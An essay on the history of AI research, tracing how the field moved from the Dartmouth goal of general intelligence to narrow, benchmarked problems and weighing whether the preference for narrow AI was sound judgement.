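# Why mainstream AI researchers favoured narrow AI over general AI, and whether they were right

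## What narrow and general AI are, and how the field turned to narrow problems

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. Its founders, in the 1950s, wanted machines with the full range of human mental abilities. By the 1990s most AI researchers were working on programs that each did a single task, such as recognising speech, reading handwritten postcodes or playing chess. This continued into the 2010s, and many researchers thought general intelligence was too hard, too vague or too far off to deserve serious researchers' time. A few dissenters replied that researchers were avoiding general AI because of the field's past failures and their own incentives.

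The dispute became more relevant in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said that general AI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them gave a definition or a test.

### Narrow and general

A narrow AI system is built for one task or domain and cannot apply what it learns to other tasks unless people rework it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and perform well across most cognitive tasks that people can do. "Human-level AI" is an older name, used in mainstream AI, for roughly the same goal.

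Chess programs are the usual example of narrow AI. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, remarked that the field had produced programs good at chess, and programs good at checking theorems in some particular logic, but none good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. A classical chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function that gives points for each piece, for a safe king, and so on. In the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the mathematician James Lighthill observed that all the chess knowledge in that function came from people, and that the computer supplied speed and reliability. Programmers also write the procedures for choosing which lines to examine, which John McCarthy, replying to Lighthill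 in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, said matter even more than the scoring.

Suppose someone now wants the same program to play draughts. The look-ahead will still work once a programmer has coded the new rules, but the evaluation function won't, because it scores bishops and castled kings and draughts has neither. Someone who understands draughts must write a new one, and the chess games the program has won don't help. A strong human chess player who takes up draughts already knows to ask what the opponent will do next and whether a trade is worth making, and picks up the rest by playing. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, describe this as a difference in where the intelligence lies, which in narrow AI is mostly with the programmer.

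Generality is different from skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (large neural networks first trained to predict text), which were general but barely articulate. Generality also comes in degrees, and humans are not fully general. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that much of human intelligence is specialised for seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Most people, for example, estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation.

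Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a guide to the field that he still updates, distinguishes several views of how general an AGI should be. According to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed a machine that can solve every problem, though critics sometimes attack that idea. Some researchers mean a system that can solve whatever people can solve. Others mean one that could solve any computable problem, which can be defined exactly in mathematics but can't be built. Wang himself means a system that can *try* any problem it can represent and get better with experience. A language model that passes enough human examinations is at least a candidate for AGI if the standard is solving what people solve, but its results are close to irrelevant if an AGI has to keep learning from experience.

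Companies have added their own definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this phrase as evidence that the term has no precise meaning and that its users define it to suit themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term altogether for that reason. The complaint is fair, but it has limited bearing on the historical question, because nobody in 1995 needed an exact definition to see that a chess program was not general AI.

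The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a thesis about minds, though people often use the phrase for AGI. Goertzel paraphrases it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* as the claim that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. Searle thought this false. In his Chinese Room argument, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols. He passes out answers that satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand a word. If the argument works, it counts against machine understanding, but not against a machine's ability to give good answers. AGI concerns that ability, so a person can agree with Searle and still expect a machine to do any job in an office.

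### From Dartmouth to the first winter

AI research began with a general aim. In August 1955 four researchers asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. Their application, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues' *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), gave the field its name. They planned to work from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their list of problems included language, abstract concepts, creativity and machines that improve themselves.

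The four proposers wrote that a good group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a summer. Later writers have exaggerated this, as when Voss and Jovanović write that McCarthy expected human-like thinking machines within a few months. The proposers' more telling misjudgement was to think that the main obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs, and that machine capacity mattered less. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018) that the world then had a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

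Real overpromising soon followed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's leading figures, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* quotes him as typical of a first generation that expected general AI in a few decades. The historian Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, goes further and treats the promises of Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell as instrumental in shaping the field. As late as 1972, "able and respected scientists" wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale.

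Lighthill was collecting such letters because Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, whether AI deserved its funding. He spent two months on the question and called the result a highly personal view. He divided the field into automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them. He called the bridge building robots, and included general problem-solving programs in it. Automation and brain modelling had produced some respectable results, but he thought the bridge was failing.

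Versions of Lighthill's argument lasted for decades. A general method has to search through combinations of possible steps, and the number of combinations multiplies rapidly as the problem grows. With thirty legal moves in each chess position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) already means 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. A faster computer can look only one or two moves further. Knowledge about the particular problem makes the search manageable, but people had to supply that knowledge. Lighthill pointed to DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings and did it well because its makers had studied the chemistry so carefully. Programs meant to be general had disappointed every time. He concluded that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever" and reported that most students of the subject did not expect one in the twentieth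 century.

McCarthy thought that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main subject, which was how problem solving works, whether in brains, chess programs or anywhere else. He agreed that programs needed knowledge, but said that researchers were still trying to find out how to represent knowledge of the world inside a computer. He conceded that inventors of general schemes had published predictions based on them, and that the schemes had not worked. He expected that one such scheme would probably prove adequate eventually, and asked only that the next inventors express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

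According to the historical overview printed with the *Lighthill Report*, academic confidence in AI collapsed in Britain, including at the funding body, and stayed low for almost a decade.

American researchers lost funding at about the same time, for partly different reasons. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that public funds had paid for most of the field's growth there, and that most of the federal share came from the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. In the 1960s the agency placed few conditions on its funding. J. C. R. Licklider, who founded its computing division, believed in "funding people, not projects", according to A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021), a reposted encyclopedia article. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to show military relevance, according to KubeDojo's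 *The Cold War Blank Check*. DARPA was also unhappy with a speech-understanding programme at Carnegie Mellon University, and it cut its AI spending in 1973 and 1974. The cuts were partly due to disappointment with AI, but the amendment applied to all defence research and would have favoured projects with a definite use whatever anyone thought about general intelligence.

People in the field use the term "AI winter" for a period when funding and interest fall after researchers fail to keep their promises. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, dates the two major ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

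### Expert systems, statistics and the subfields

Expert systems boomed between the AI winters and put Lighthill's observation to commercial use. Programmers interviewed a specialist and wrote down their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. The program then applied the rules to produce a diagnosis or a parts list. Governments also began funding AI again. Britain's £350 million Alvey programme began in 1983 in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The boom was over by the end of the decade. The rules failed on cases their writers had not foreseen, companies found them expensive to keep up to date, and the market for the special computers that ran the systems collapsed in 1987.

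Most of the systems that failed in that second collapse were narrow. An expert system for configuring computers, for example, was designed only for that task. By the 1990s, researchers had seen general schemes fail in the 1960s and narrow products fail to last in the 1980s, and this record does not by itself show that they should avoid generality. Many concluded that they should avoid promising too much, which is easier to justify.

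Researchers then took on even narrower goals and were much better at reaching them. They stopped trying to write down all the rules and instead fitted statistical models to data, then measured the errors on a fixed test. They did this early in speech recognition and later in machine translation. Bayesian networks, which represent a problem as a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, let programs reason about uncertain evidence. Pennachin and Goertzel grant that these networks succeeded in many narrow domains, provided that somebody supplied a reasonably accurate model of the domain, but learning the model was very hard. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, though it could not play draughts.

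Meanwhile the field was splitting into specialities, much as Lighthill had predicted. Planning, vision, language processing, robotics and machine learning each developed their own methods, and often their own conferences and journals. Brooks, who helped found two breakaway groups, estimates that there were at least twenty or thirty. The specialities became research communities in their own right, although Lighthill had expected them to be absorbed into the industries and sciences that used them. For this period, "mainstream AI research" means these communities' work, published in the main academic AI and machine-learning conferences and journals and paid for by the usual research funders.

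Wang and Brooks give different accounts of whether these researchers had given up on general intelligence. Wang writes that mainstream AI moved away from general-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard. Brooks insists that general intelligence "has always been the goal", however narrow the results looked, and that researchers chose toy problems because their tools allowed progress on them. Both accounts can be true if Brooks is describing why people entered the field and Wang is describing the work they did in it.

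### The name AGI and the people who used it

The 1990s were a bad time to work on general AI. Ben Goertzel recalled to Musser that anyone who even mentioned building a real thinking machine was taken for "a nutcase". The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared outside the field and went almost unnoticed. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on future arms races, for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud added that these systems need not be conscious, so the term does not depend on Searle's question of whether a machine can have a mind.

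The phrase turned up again around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". By Goertzel's account, Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence" by email, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. A 2023 profile of Legg in TIME gives the same account, but Voss and Jovanović credit Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly. Goertzel's version is probably more reliable, since he is turning down credit that others often give him. He also rejected the name "strong AI", partly because Searle had given it another meaning and partly because it seemed rude to imply that everyone else's work, including Deep Blue, was "weak AI".

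An organised community followed, beginning with a workshop of about forty researchers in 2006, the year Wang says the book finally appeared. An annual conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Goertzel, Wang, Voss and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, are the best known of those who argued from about 2000 that researchers should work on general intelligence directly. Many of them saw AGI as the original AI, renamed because others had taken the old name.

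The general AI research community was very small. Brooks, writing critically, counted 47 papers in its journal's first ten years, and he said that most were theoretical and none described a system that showed intelligence in any meaningful way. One of the half-dozen major computer vision journals had published 2,080 articles since 1987, or nearly seventy a year, compared with about five a year in the general AI journal.

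### What sceptics were sceptical about

People who dismissed AGI in these years could mean that it was impossible, that it was far off, or that it was a poor thing to work on at the time. These three claims are easily confused in conversation, but the arguments for them are quite different.

Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that computers can never achieve AGI, but the main figures in this history did not believe this. Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the year 2000. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated their work like building a perpetual motion machine, and replied that thinking machines, unlike perpetual motion, break no law of physics. This answers the comparison well, though colleagues who made it may only have meant that such projects attract cranks.

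The claim that AGI is far off is a forecast. It needs evidence about rates of progress and what remains to be done, and events can refute it. Brooks held this view in 2018 while maintaining that nearly all AI researchers wanted to achieve AGI.

Advising researchers not to work on AGI now requires comparing it with what else they could be doing, as well as judging how near it is. Someone who thinks AGI is quite near can still accept the advice, because they believe narrow research is the fastest way to reach it, while a person who expects it to take a century can want to start immediately because the work will take so long.

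Wang lists eight objections to AGI research that he and Goertzel answered in the proceedings of the 2006 workshop. Two of them, that AGI cannot exist and that there is no such thing as general intelligence, are claims about possibility. Five concern whether the work is worth doing, on the grounds that special-purpose systems perform better, that existing AI already covers the ground, or that the research is unfruitful, hype or dangerous. Only one, that it is too early to work on AGI, is about time. It combines a forecast that AGI is far off with advice not to work on it yet. That advice depends on a further premise, that researchers can solve the pieces separately first and put them together later. Pennachin and Goertzel denied this premise. They argued that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind, so a field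 that waits for the pieces may find that they do not fit together.

A working AGI would show that AGI is possible and how far off it had been. It would not settle whether researchers in 1995 should have been trying to build one, because the system might have grown out of narrow work, and the direct approaches available in 1995 might have failed however much funding they received.

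## How strong the preference for narrow AI was

If AI researchers had turned away from general intelligence by the 1990s, their papers should show it. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) covers the papers from AAAI-90, the 1990 meeting of the main American AI conference. One reader went through 150 of the 160 papers, leaving out ten that he didn't understand or couldn't classify under the survey's scheme. For each paper, he recorded what the researchers had produced, such as a formal model, an algorithm or a whole system, and how they had tried to show that it worked.

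Nearly all the papers fell into two groups. Cohen called 104 of them model-centred. These presented a formal model of some kind of reasoning, or the design and analysis of an algorithm. Another 37 were system-centred and described a program whose parts worked together on a problem too big for one algorithm. Eight papers did both and one did neither. Cohen's complaint about method was that the theorists rarely tried their ideas in a working system, and the builders rarely said what they expected their systems to do.

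The two groups do not correspond to narrow and general AI, because a program that only did diagnosis counted as a system if it had enough parts, and much of the theory concerned methods that might work on many problems. One favourite test was N-Queens, the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Researchers used it because it is about the simplest problem in which every choice restricts the others. Minton and three colleagues worked out why a neural network did so well on problems of this kind, then used the explanation to design an algorithm that could schedule space shuttle payloads.

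So the typical AAAI-90 author was working on one piece of intelligence, rather than on the equivalent of a chess program or a general intelligence. Cohen remarked that people could argue about whether it made sense to study intelligence "piecewise", with one person solving vision and another planning until someday they built a robot together. He put the question aside because his subject was methods.

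One of his counts does bear on generality. He found that four of the 150 papers had tested a technique's coverage, meaning how well it handled a range of different problems. Only one clearly aimed to cover every type of problem in its area. That paper listed six basic operations in processing knowledge, including classification, probabilistic reasoning and learning, and tested its design on three of them. Researchers who cared a great deal about generality would presumably have checked for it more often. But AAAI-90 authors did little testing of any kind, and only 42 per cent of the papers described any trials beyond a single worked example.

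These figures could also miss researchers who were pursuing general AI, because their papers could look like small technical results. Cohen singled out for praise a paper in which Tambe and Rosenbloom analysed how long a program takes to find which of its if–then rules apply to a situation. They showed that if programmers restrict the rules in a certain way, the time grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. Paul Rosenbloom was one of the creators of Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a design meant to combine memory, learning, reasoning and action in one system. Soar ran on rules of this sort, and it had to match them quickly if it was ever to be generally intelligent.

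The survey has other limits. Cohen acknowledged that he had no second reader to check the classifications against. He covered only one conference in one year, at the start of the period. AAAI had received 926 submissions, but about five in six were not in the survey, and we don't know how many of those were more ambitious than the papers he covered.

Cohen also quoted Matt Ginsberg, who took the theorists' side and compared AI to medieval chemistry. Whatever alchemists designed to turn lead into gold, they would fail until somebody invented nuclear physics. Ginsberg thought AI theorists were trying to invent their field's equivalent of nuclear physics, and in the meantime "systems are premature". This is the "too early" objection, which does not reject the goal of general AI. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had drawn the opposite lesson. They argued that because people understood intelligence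 so poorly, the best way to learn about it was to build programs and be surprised by them. Lenat was by then six years into Cyc, a project to write down enough common-sense knowledge to support a general AI. Mainstream researchers were therefore arguing over whether to start well before anyone organised an AGI movement.

### Counting the people who worked on AGI directly

About forty people attended the 2006 AGI workshop, a small number compared with the 926 papers submitted to one American conference in 1990. But the workshop drew only people who had adopted the new label and could make the trip, so it missed others who shared the aim but called it something else. Even Wang and Goertzel, who were enthusiasts, described the research at the time only as "producing publications and preliminary results".

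The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, later tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 and called this a lower bound. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, in 37 countries.

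Almost all of the increase from 45 to 72 came from better searching. For the second survey, the researchers added databases of companies and of published code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. Using this wider search to look again at 2017, they found 70 projects that had been active then. Thirteen of those had stopped by 2020, leaving 57, and fifteen others had appeared.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted projects that had the potential to become AGI or contribute to it, even if their developers did not describe them as AGI. They therefore included Soar, Cyc and the Human Brain Project, a large European effort to simulate the brain. They made a separate list of groups that announced a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it. They relied on published information, searched mostly in English, and warned that other people might classify the same projects differently.

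The counts have two weaknesses as evidence of how strong the preference for narrow AI was. They count DeepMind and a tiny start-up as one project each, although the largest project had more than a hundred times the staff of the smallest. They also come without a matching count of narrow projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues write that most AI research and development is narrow, and that the difficulty of AGI led most of the field elsewhere, but they offer this as background and did not set out to measure it.

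About half of the 2020 projects were also in private companies, which makes the list a poor guide to university departments in 1995. Still, direct work on AGI was rare. Even with generous criteria and three years to improve the search, the researchers found only a few dozen groups worldwide. Brooks's comparison of the AGI journal with a computer vision journal supports the same conclusion.

### What the advocates remember

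A research community might be small because other researchers disapproved of it or because they found other work more worthwhile. The evidence for disapproval comes mostly from people's memories. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, the host Hannah Fry said that Legg had been talking about AGI since the days when it was, in his words, "the lunatic fringe". Legg recalled that when he suggested the name "AGI", a typical AI system just played poker or turned text into speech.

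He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI with applicants for jobs at DeepMind to see how they reacted, because many people "found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent deep learning researchers, had thought him "pretty crazy" for giving even odds on human-level AI by 2028. Wang writes that general-purpose systems and human-level AI became "less taboo (though still far from popular)" after the revival of the mid-2000s.

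In 2005 John Markoff reported in the New York Times that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. An engineer who built a speech recogniser and called it something other than AI was avoiding a word associated with broken promises, not rejecting general intelligence. Some of the scorn that AGI advocates remember probably came from the same embarrassment, which was strongest towards people whose aims most resembled the old promises. This embarrassment lasted a long time in some places. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House avoided any association with AGI.

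I would be surprised if the stigma described in these recollections were invented, although Legg, Wang and Goertzel all had a stake in the subject, and Legg's great later success makes early ridicule a better story. They disagree about what AGI is but agree about how people treated it. Their accounts are also not all hindsight, since Pennachin and Goertzel complained in print in the 2000s, before AGI had any successes, that colleagues treated their work like a perpetual motion machine.

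People's memories can't show what proportion of researchers scoffed at general AI, because people remember the colleague who laughed and forget the ones who shrugged or agreed. Memories are also a poor guide to exactly what the scoffers rejected. According to Legg, Hinton and Bengio thought a date for human-level AI was crazy, and both had changed their minds about it by 2023. Legg does not report either of them saying that machines could never reach human level, or that nobody should try.

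Some advocates of general AI give a milder account, in which researchers changed their goals without anyone forbidding the old ones. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, describe a gradual move to more "manageable" and "realistic" goals, and quote a leading textbook that approves of the change. According to the textbook, researchers now tended to build on existing theories, rely on theorems and experiments over intuition, and show that their work mattered outside toy examples. A researcher could accept all of these standards and still want general AI, though an early design for a whole mind would have trouble meeting them.

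### Human-level AI inside the mainstream

The main American AI association, AAAI, repeatedly supported work on general intelligence between 2004 and 2007, which suggests the subject was not taboo. It held a symposium in autumn 2004 on achieving human-level intelligence through integrated systems, and its AI Magazine devoted a special issue to the same theme in 2006. Another AAAI symposium in spring 2006, "Between a Rock and a Hard Place", applied principles from cognitive science to AI's hardest problems. The association's main conference also held special sessions on systems that combine several abilities. Nils Nilsson and Ronald Brachman, both former AAAI presidents, urged colleagues to pursue general intelligence again. Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, published a book on how to build a mind with common sense.

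Wang, who had good reason to stress the field's hostility, says that these calls came from both inside and outside the mainstream. He also points out that anniversaries are a good time to review the big picture, and the Dartmouth meeting turned fifty in 2006. Calling for a return to the original goal takes little effort, and a symposium lasts only a few days. Such calls also presuppose that most people had left that goal. The meetings are good evidence that respected researchers could discuss human-level AI with their peers, but they only weakly suggest that many people were working on it.

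Cognitive architectures are better evidence, because they took decades of work and needed funding. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, started the Soar architecture. ACT-R, a rival architecture, grew out of psychology. When several of its if–then rules fit a situation, it applies the one it estimates to be most useful. Its developers say it is moving closer to a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. Both architectures were still active in 2020, when Fitzgerald and colleagues found a cluster of academic AGI projects with intellectual goals. Military research agencies such as DARPA funded many of these projects.

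These projects show that researchers could pursue a general aim and still get a university post or a grant. They are less clearly examples of general AI. To make ACT-R do a new task, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or controlling an aircraft, researchers write a new model with its own assumptions. The architecture is general, but people still do much of the work of adapting it to each task. A funder could also value ACT-R purely as a theory of human psychology and have no opinion about AGI.

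### What the mainstream doubted

Little of this evidence suggests that mainstream researchers thought general AI was impossible, and they probably did not. Some critics did, and Wang and Goertzel answered them in 2006. But AAAI is unlikely to have held a symposium on achieving general AI if its members generally believed it was impossible, and in Ginsberg's analogy the alchemist does get gold once the physics is in place.

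The evidence moderately supports the view that mainstream researchers thought general AI was far off. TIME reports that most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecast until quite recently, and Ginsberg's analogy suggests a long wait. Neither source gives a date the doubters would have accepted, and polls of researchers are a better guide to when they expected it.

The best-supported claim is that most mainstream researchers treated general AI as a poor thing to work on at the time. The small number of AGI projects, the piecemeal research at AAAI-90 and the appeals to return to the old goal all fit this claim. The evidence is much stronger for what researchers did than for what they believed. Someone who spent the 1990s on speech recognition may have agreed with Ginsberg that whole systems were premature, feared looking like a dreamer, or simply liked working on speech.

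## The case that the preference was sound judgement

A researcher choosing a project in 1995 could pass over general AI without thinking it impossible. Nobody had a theory to build it from. Narrow problems were easier to divide among researchers and to measure, the results were useful, and grand promises had hurt the field before. Wang and Goertzel answered most of these points in their introduction to the 2007 proceedings of the AGI workshop, and both did so in other writings of those years. They were most convincing against the charge that AGI was all hype, and least convincing against the charge that AGI research had produced very little.

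### No theory to build from

Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, a sceptical magazine article from the mid-2000s, uses an example from Terry Winograd, who wrote a famous early language program, to show how much a program must know before it can tell whom a pronoun refers to. When a city committee refuses a group a parade permit "because they feared violence", readers know at once that "they" are the committee. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the group, although the grammar is the same. To tell the difference, a program must know about committees and protests.

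Researchers had no general way to give a program that knowledge. Cyc's staff were typing it in and had missed several of their own deadlines. Copying the brain looked no easier. Biologists had mapped all of the roughly 300 neurons in a small worm, *C. elegans*, and their 7,000 or so connections, but Kassan pointed out that nobody had managed to build a working computer model of them. More than a decade later, Brooks (2017) reported that a project to simulate the worm was, by its members' own account, less than halfway done.

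Kassan also offered a much weaker argument, based on a calculation. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion connections. At one line of code for each, a simulation would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and very large software projects tend to fail. But nobody writes a line of code for each connection in a neural network. A fairly short program adjusts the strengths of the connections as it goes through examples, and neural networks already worked this way in the 1980s. Kassan noticed that all the complexity might be in the data rather than the code and called the distinction unimportant, but the comparison with Windows depends on it.

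Brooks is a better witness, because he wanted general AI. He went into robotics hoping to build machines that live in the world as animals do. Yet in 2017 he judged that AGI research was mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense that had troubled AI for at least fifty years. He had spent the 1980s and 1990s in two rival fields, artificial life and the simulation of adaptive behaviour, which made some progress towards complete artificial creatures but then stalled too. He was sure that general AI was possible in principle, but wondered whether people were clever enough to work out how to build it.

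The best-known version of the "too early" argument comes from Andrew Ng, who said in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was talking about the dangers of AI, and the comparison works less well against people who wanted to build general AI. Nobody can do much about crowding on Mars before anyone lives there, but engineers can work on the rockets needed to reach it, and AGI researchers saw their own work as more like building those rockets.

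Pennachin and Goertzel had already replied to the "too early" argument by saying that abilities built separately might never fit together. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave another reply, to those waiting for better computers. Faster machines make some hard problems easy, he wrote, but there will always be others for which a system has too little knowledge and too little time. He thought intelligence consists in coping with this shortage. If so, researchers could study it on the computers they had.

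That is a fair answer about computers, at least for people who accept Wang's definition, but it doesn't supply a theory of general intelligence, and other supporters of general AI admitted that one was missing. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), which set out an engineering approach to strong AI, conceded that existing knowledge "falls well short" of what normal step-by-step research would need, and that recent advances in decision theory and the mathematics of information had not shown an obvious way forward. It called for a change of paradigm. If people who wanted AGI were still looking for a starting point in 2017, a researcher who saw none in 1995 had good grounds for working on something else. The sceptics' position was also incomplete, however, because telling researchers that it is too early is little help unless somebody says what would have to change before they could start.

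### Dividing the problem

Separate teams can design an aircraft's engines and wings because they agree beforehand how much thrust the engines must deliver and where they will attach. AI researchers divided intelligence into vision, language, planning and so on without agreeing how the parts would connect. Even so, according to Wang, Ronald Brachman, one of the AAAI presidents who wanted the field to return to general intelligence, favoured developing the separate functions first and joining them up afterwards.

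Brooks thought the field had divided the problem badly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history published by the Association for Computing Machinery, quotes his complaint about "a retreat into specialized subproblems". He preferred to start with a whole but very simple creature. Insects have tiny brains, but they move fluently and cooperate on complicated tasks, so he wanted robots that dealt directly with their surroundings, as insects do.

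AGI researchers had to divide the problem as well. In a 2007 talk in Shanghai, Wang said that every AGI project splits its goal into subproblems and solves them one by one. He planned his own system, NARS, a program that reasons from its experience, in four stages. Each stage gives the program's logic a more expressive language and more rules of inference, and the programmers then adjust its memory and control to match. Every stage produces a complete reasoner with limited abilities, whereas a conventional plan would have produced an excellent memory or planner first and no reasoner until the end.

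So both sides divided the problem, but they disagreed about how to divide it. Wang's main argument against dividing it by task was that a solution to one problem mixes general principles with tricks that only work there, and that separating them afterwards is very difficult or impossible. He compared general intelligence to a pair of hands. For any job, somebody can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but a box of tools can't replace hands, because something has to pick up the right tool and use it. He wanted to start by building the hands, a general core that would choose a tool for each problem, run it and check the result. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later book, Wang and Goertzel likewise denied that simply bundling special systems together could produce a general one.

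The point about the hands is good, but the claim about tricks was too strong even then, because researchers could sometimes separate the general part of their work from the rest. A chess program's look-ahead can be reused for draughts. Minton and his colleagues presented work on the N-Queens puzzle at AAAI-90 that led to an algorithm for practical scheduling.

Wang also had no evidence that his way of dividing the problem was better. His guide lists a difficulty for each strategy. If people develop the parts separately, the parts may rest on incompatible theories. Allen Newell wanted to design the whole architecture first and then its modules, but it is hard to say where one mental function ends and the next begins. Wang's strategy was to extend a single technique until it did everything, but the technique might not extend that far. None of these strategies had produced general AI by 2007.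 Researchers who divided the problem by task at least had working parts, even if those parts never combined into a general system.

### Measuring progress

In AI's early decades, the people who wrote programs often judged them too, using examples they had chosen themselves. Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, made fun of the results in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), writing that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". Researchers answered this charge in public by appealing to the dignity of science, but in private they were proud of trying weird ideas, which they thought was the only way to make progress. McDermott agreed that weird ideas were necessary but, in Ireson-Paine's summary, complained that these ideas and the habits of hacker culture had crippled the field's self-discipline.

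One of his targets was the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers name pieces of code as a reminder of what they are for, and a name is wishful if it describes what the programmer hopes the code will do. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*, a glossary entry, gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples. A procedure called UNDERSTAND might only look for certain words in a sentence and pick out a stored reply, and it would do the same under any other name. But people who read the code, including the programmer who wrote it, start with the impression that the program understands sentences.

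McDermott suggested calling such a procedure G0034 and then seeing whether its programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. He raised the same objection to the wishful word "general" in the name of the General Problem Solver, a program Newell and Simon wrote in the 1950s. The name had caused a great deal of excitement, and he thought "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less.

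He also described a researcher who builds version I of a program, lists its faults, and writes as though version II, which will correct them, already exists. Version II never appears, but other people avoid the problem because it looks solved, so the paper delays further research on it.

McDermott admitted to making these mistakes himself. In his last paragraph, he said that most AI workers were responsible people who did good work despite the pitfalls, and that other fields probably had faults just as bad. The paper is a satire by an insider and doesn't measure how common the mistakes were. But it does show how a research community could believe it was making progress when it wasn't. The danger was greatest for programs with large and vague aims, because nobody could say exactly what they had failed to do.

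Shared benchmarks were the field's best protection against this. Suppose an organiser collects 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits from envelopes and pays people to label each one with the correct digit. The organiser gives every team the same 60,000 labelled pictures to train its program on and keeps the other 10,000 hidden. The organiser then tests each program on the hidden pictures and scores it by the percentage it gets wrong. Because all the teams have the same data and take the same test, they can compare their scores directly.

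The hidden test exposes programs that have only memorised their examples. A program that stored the 60,000 training pictures and looked up the answers would be perfect in any demonstration that used those pictures. On new handwriting, it would have to guess among ten digits and would get about nine out of ten wrong.

Researchers can also use a large test to judge which improvements are real. If a program's true error rate is 2 per cent, chance will typically shift its measured error rate on 10,000 digits by about √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. A rival that gets 1 per cent wrong is almost certainly better, but one that gets 1.9 per cent wrong may only have been lucky. Calling the main procedure UNDERSTAND rather than G0034 does not change the score, and a planned version II cannot be scored until someone writes it.

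Benchmarks can give a false impression of progress if people use the hidden test too often. If twenty teams submit new programs that are no better than the old one, and each has a one in twenty chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one will seem to be an advance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Organisers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of entries and bringing in fresh test data.

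American speech researchers began taking common tests of this kind in the late 1980s, when DARPA required them of the groups it funded. Much of the field still lacked anything similar. Cohen complained that people who built systems at AAAI-90 rarely said what they expected the systems to do. A benchmark needs a task, such as reading digits or transcribing speech, with right answers that people can agree on and collect by the thousand. The nearest thing for general intelligence was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. It was a poor measure of small advances because a weak program could do well through tricks.

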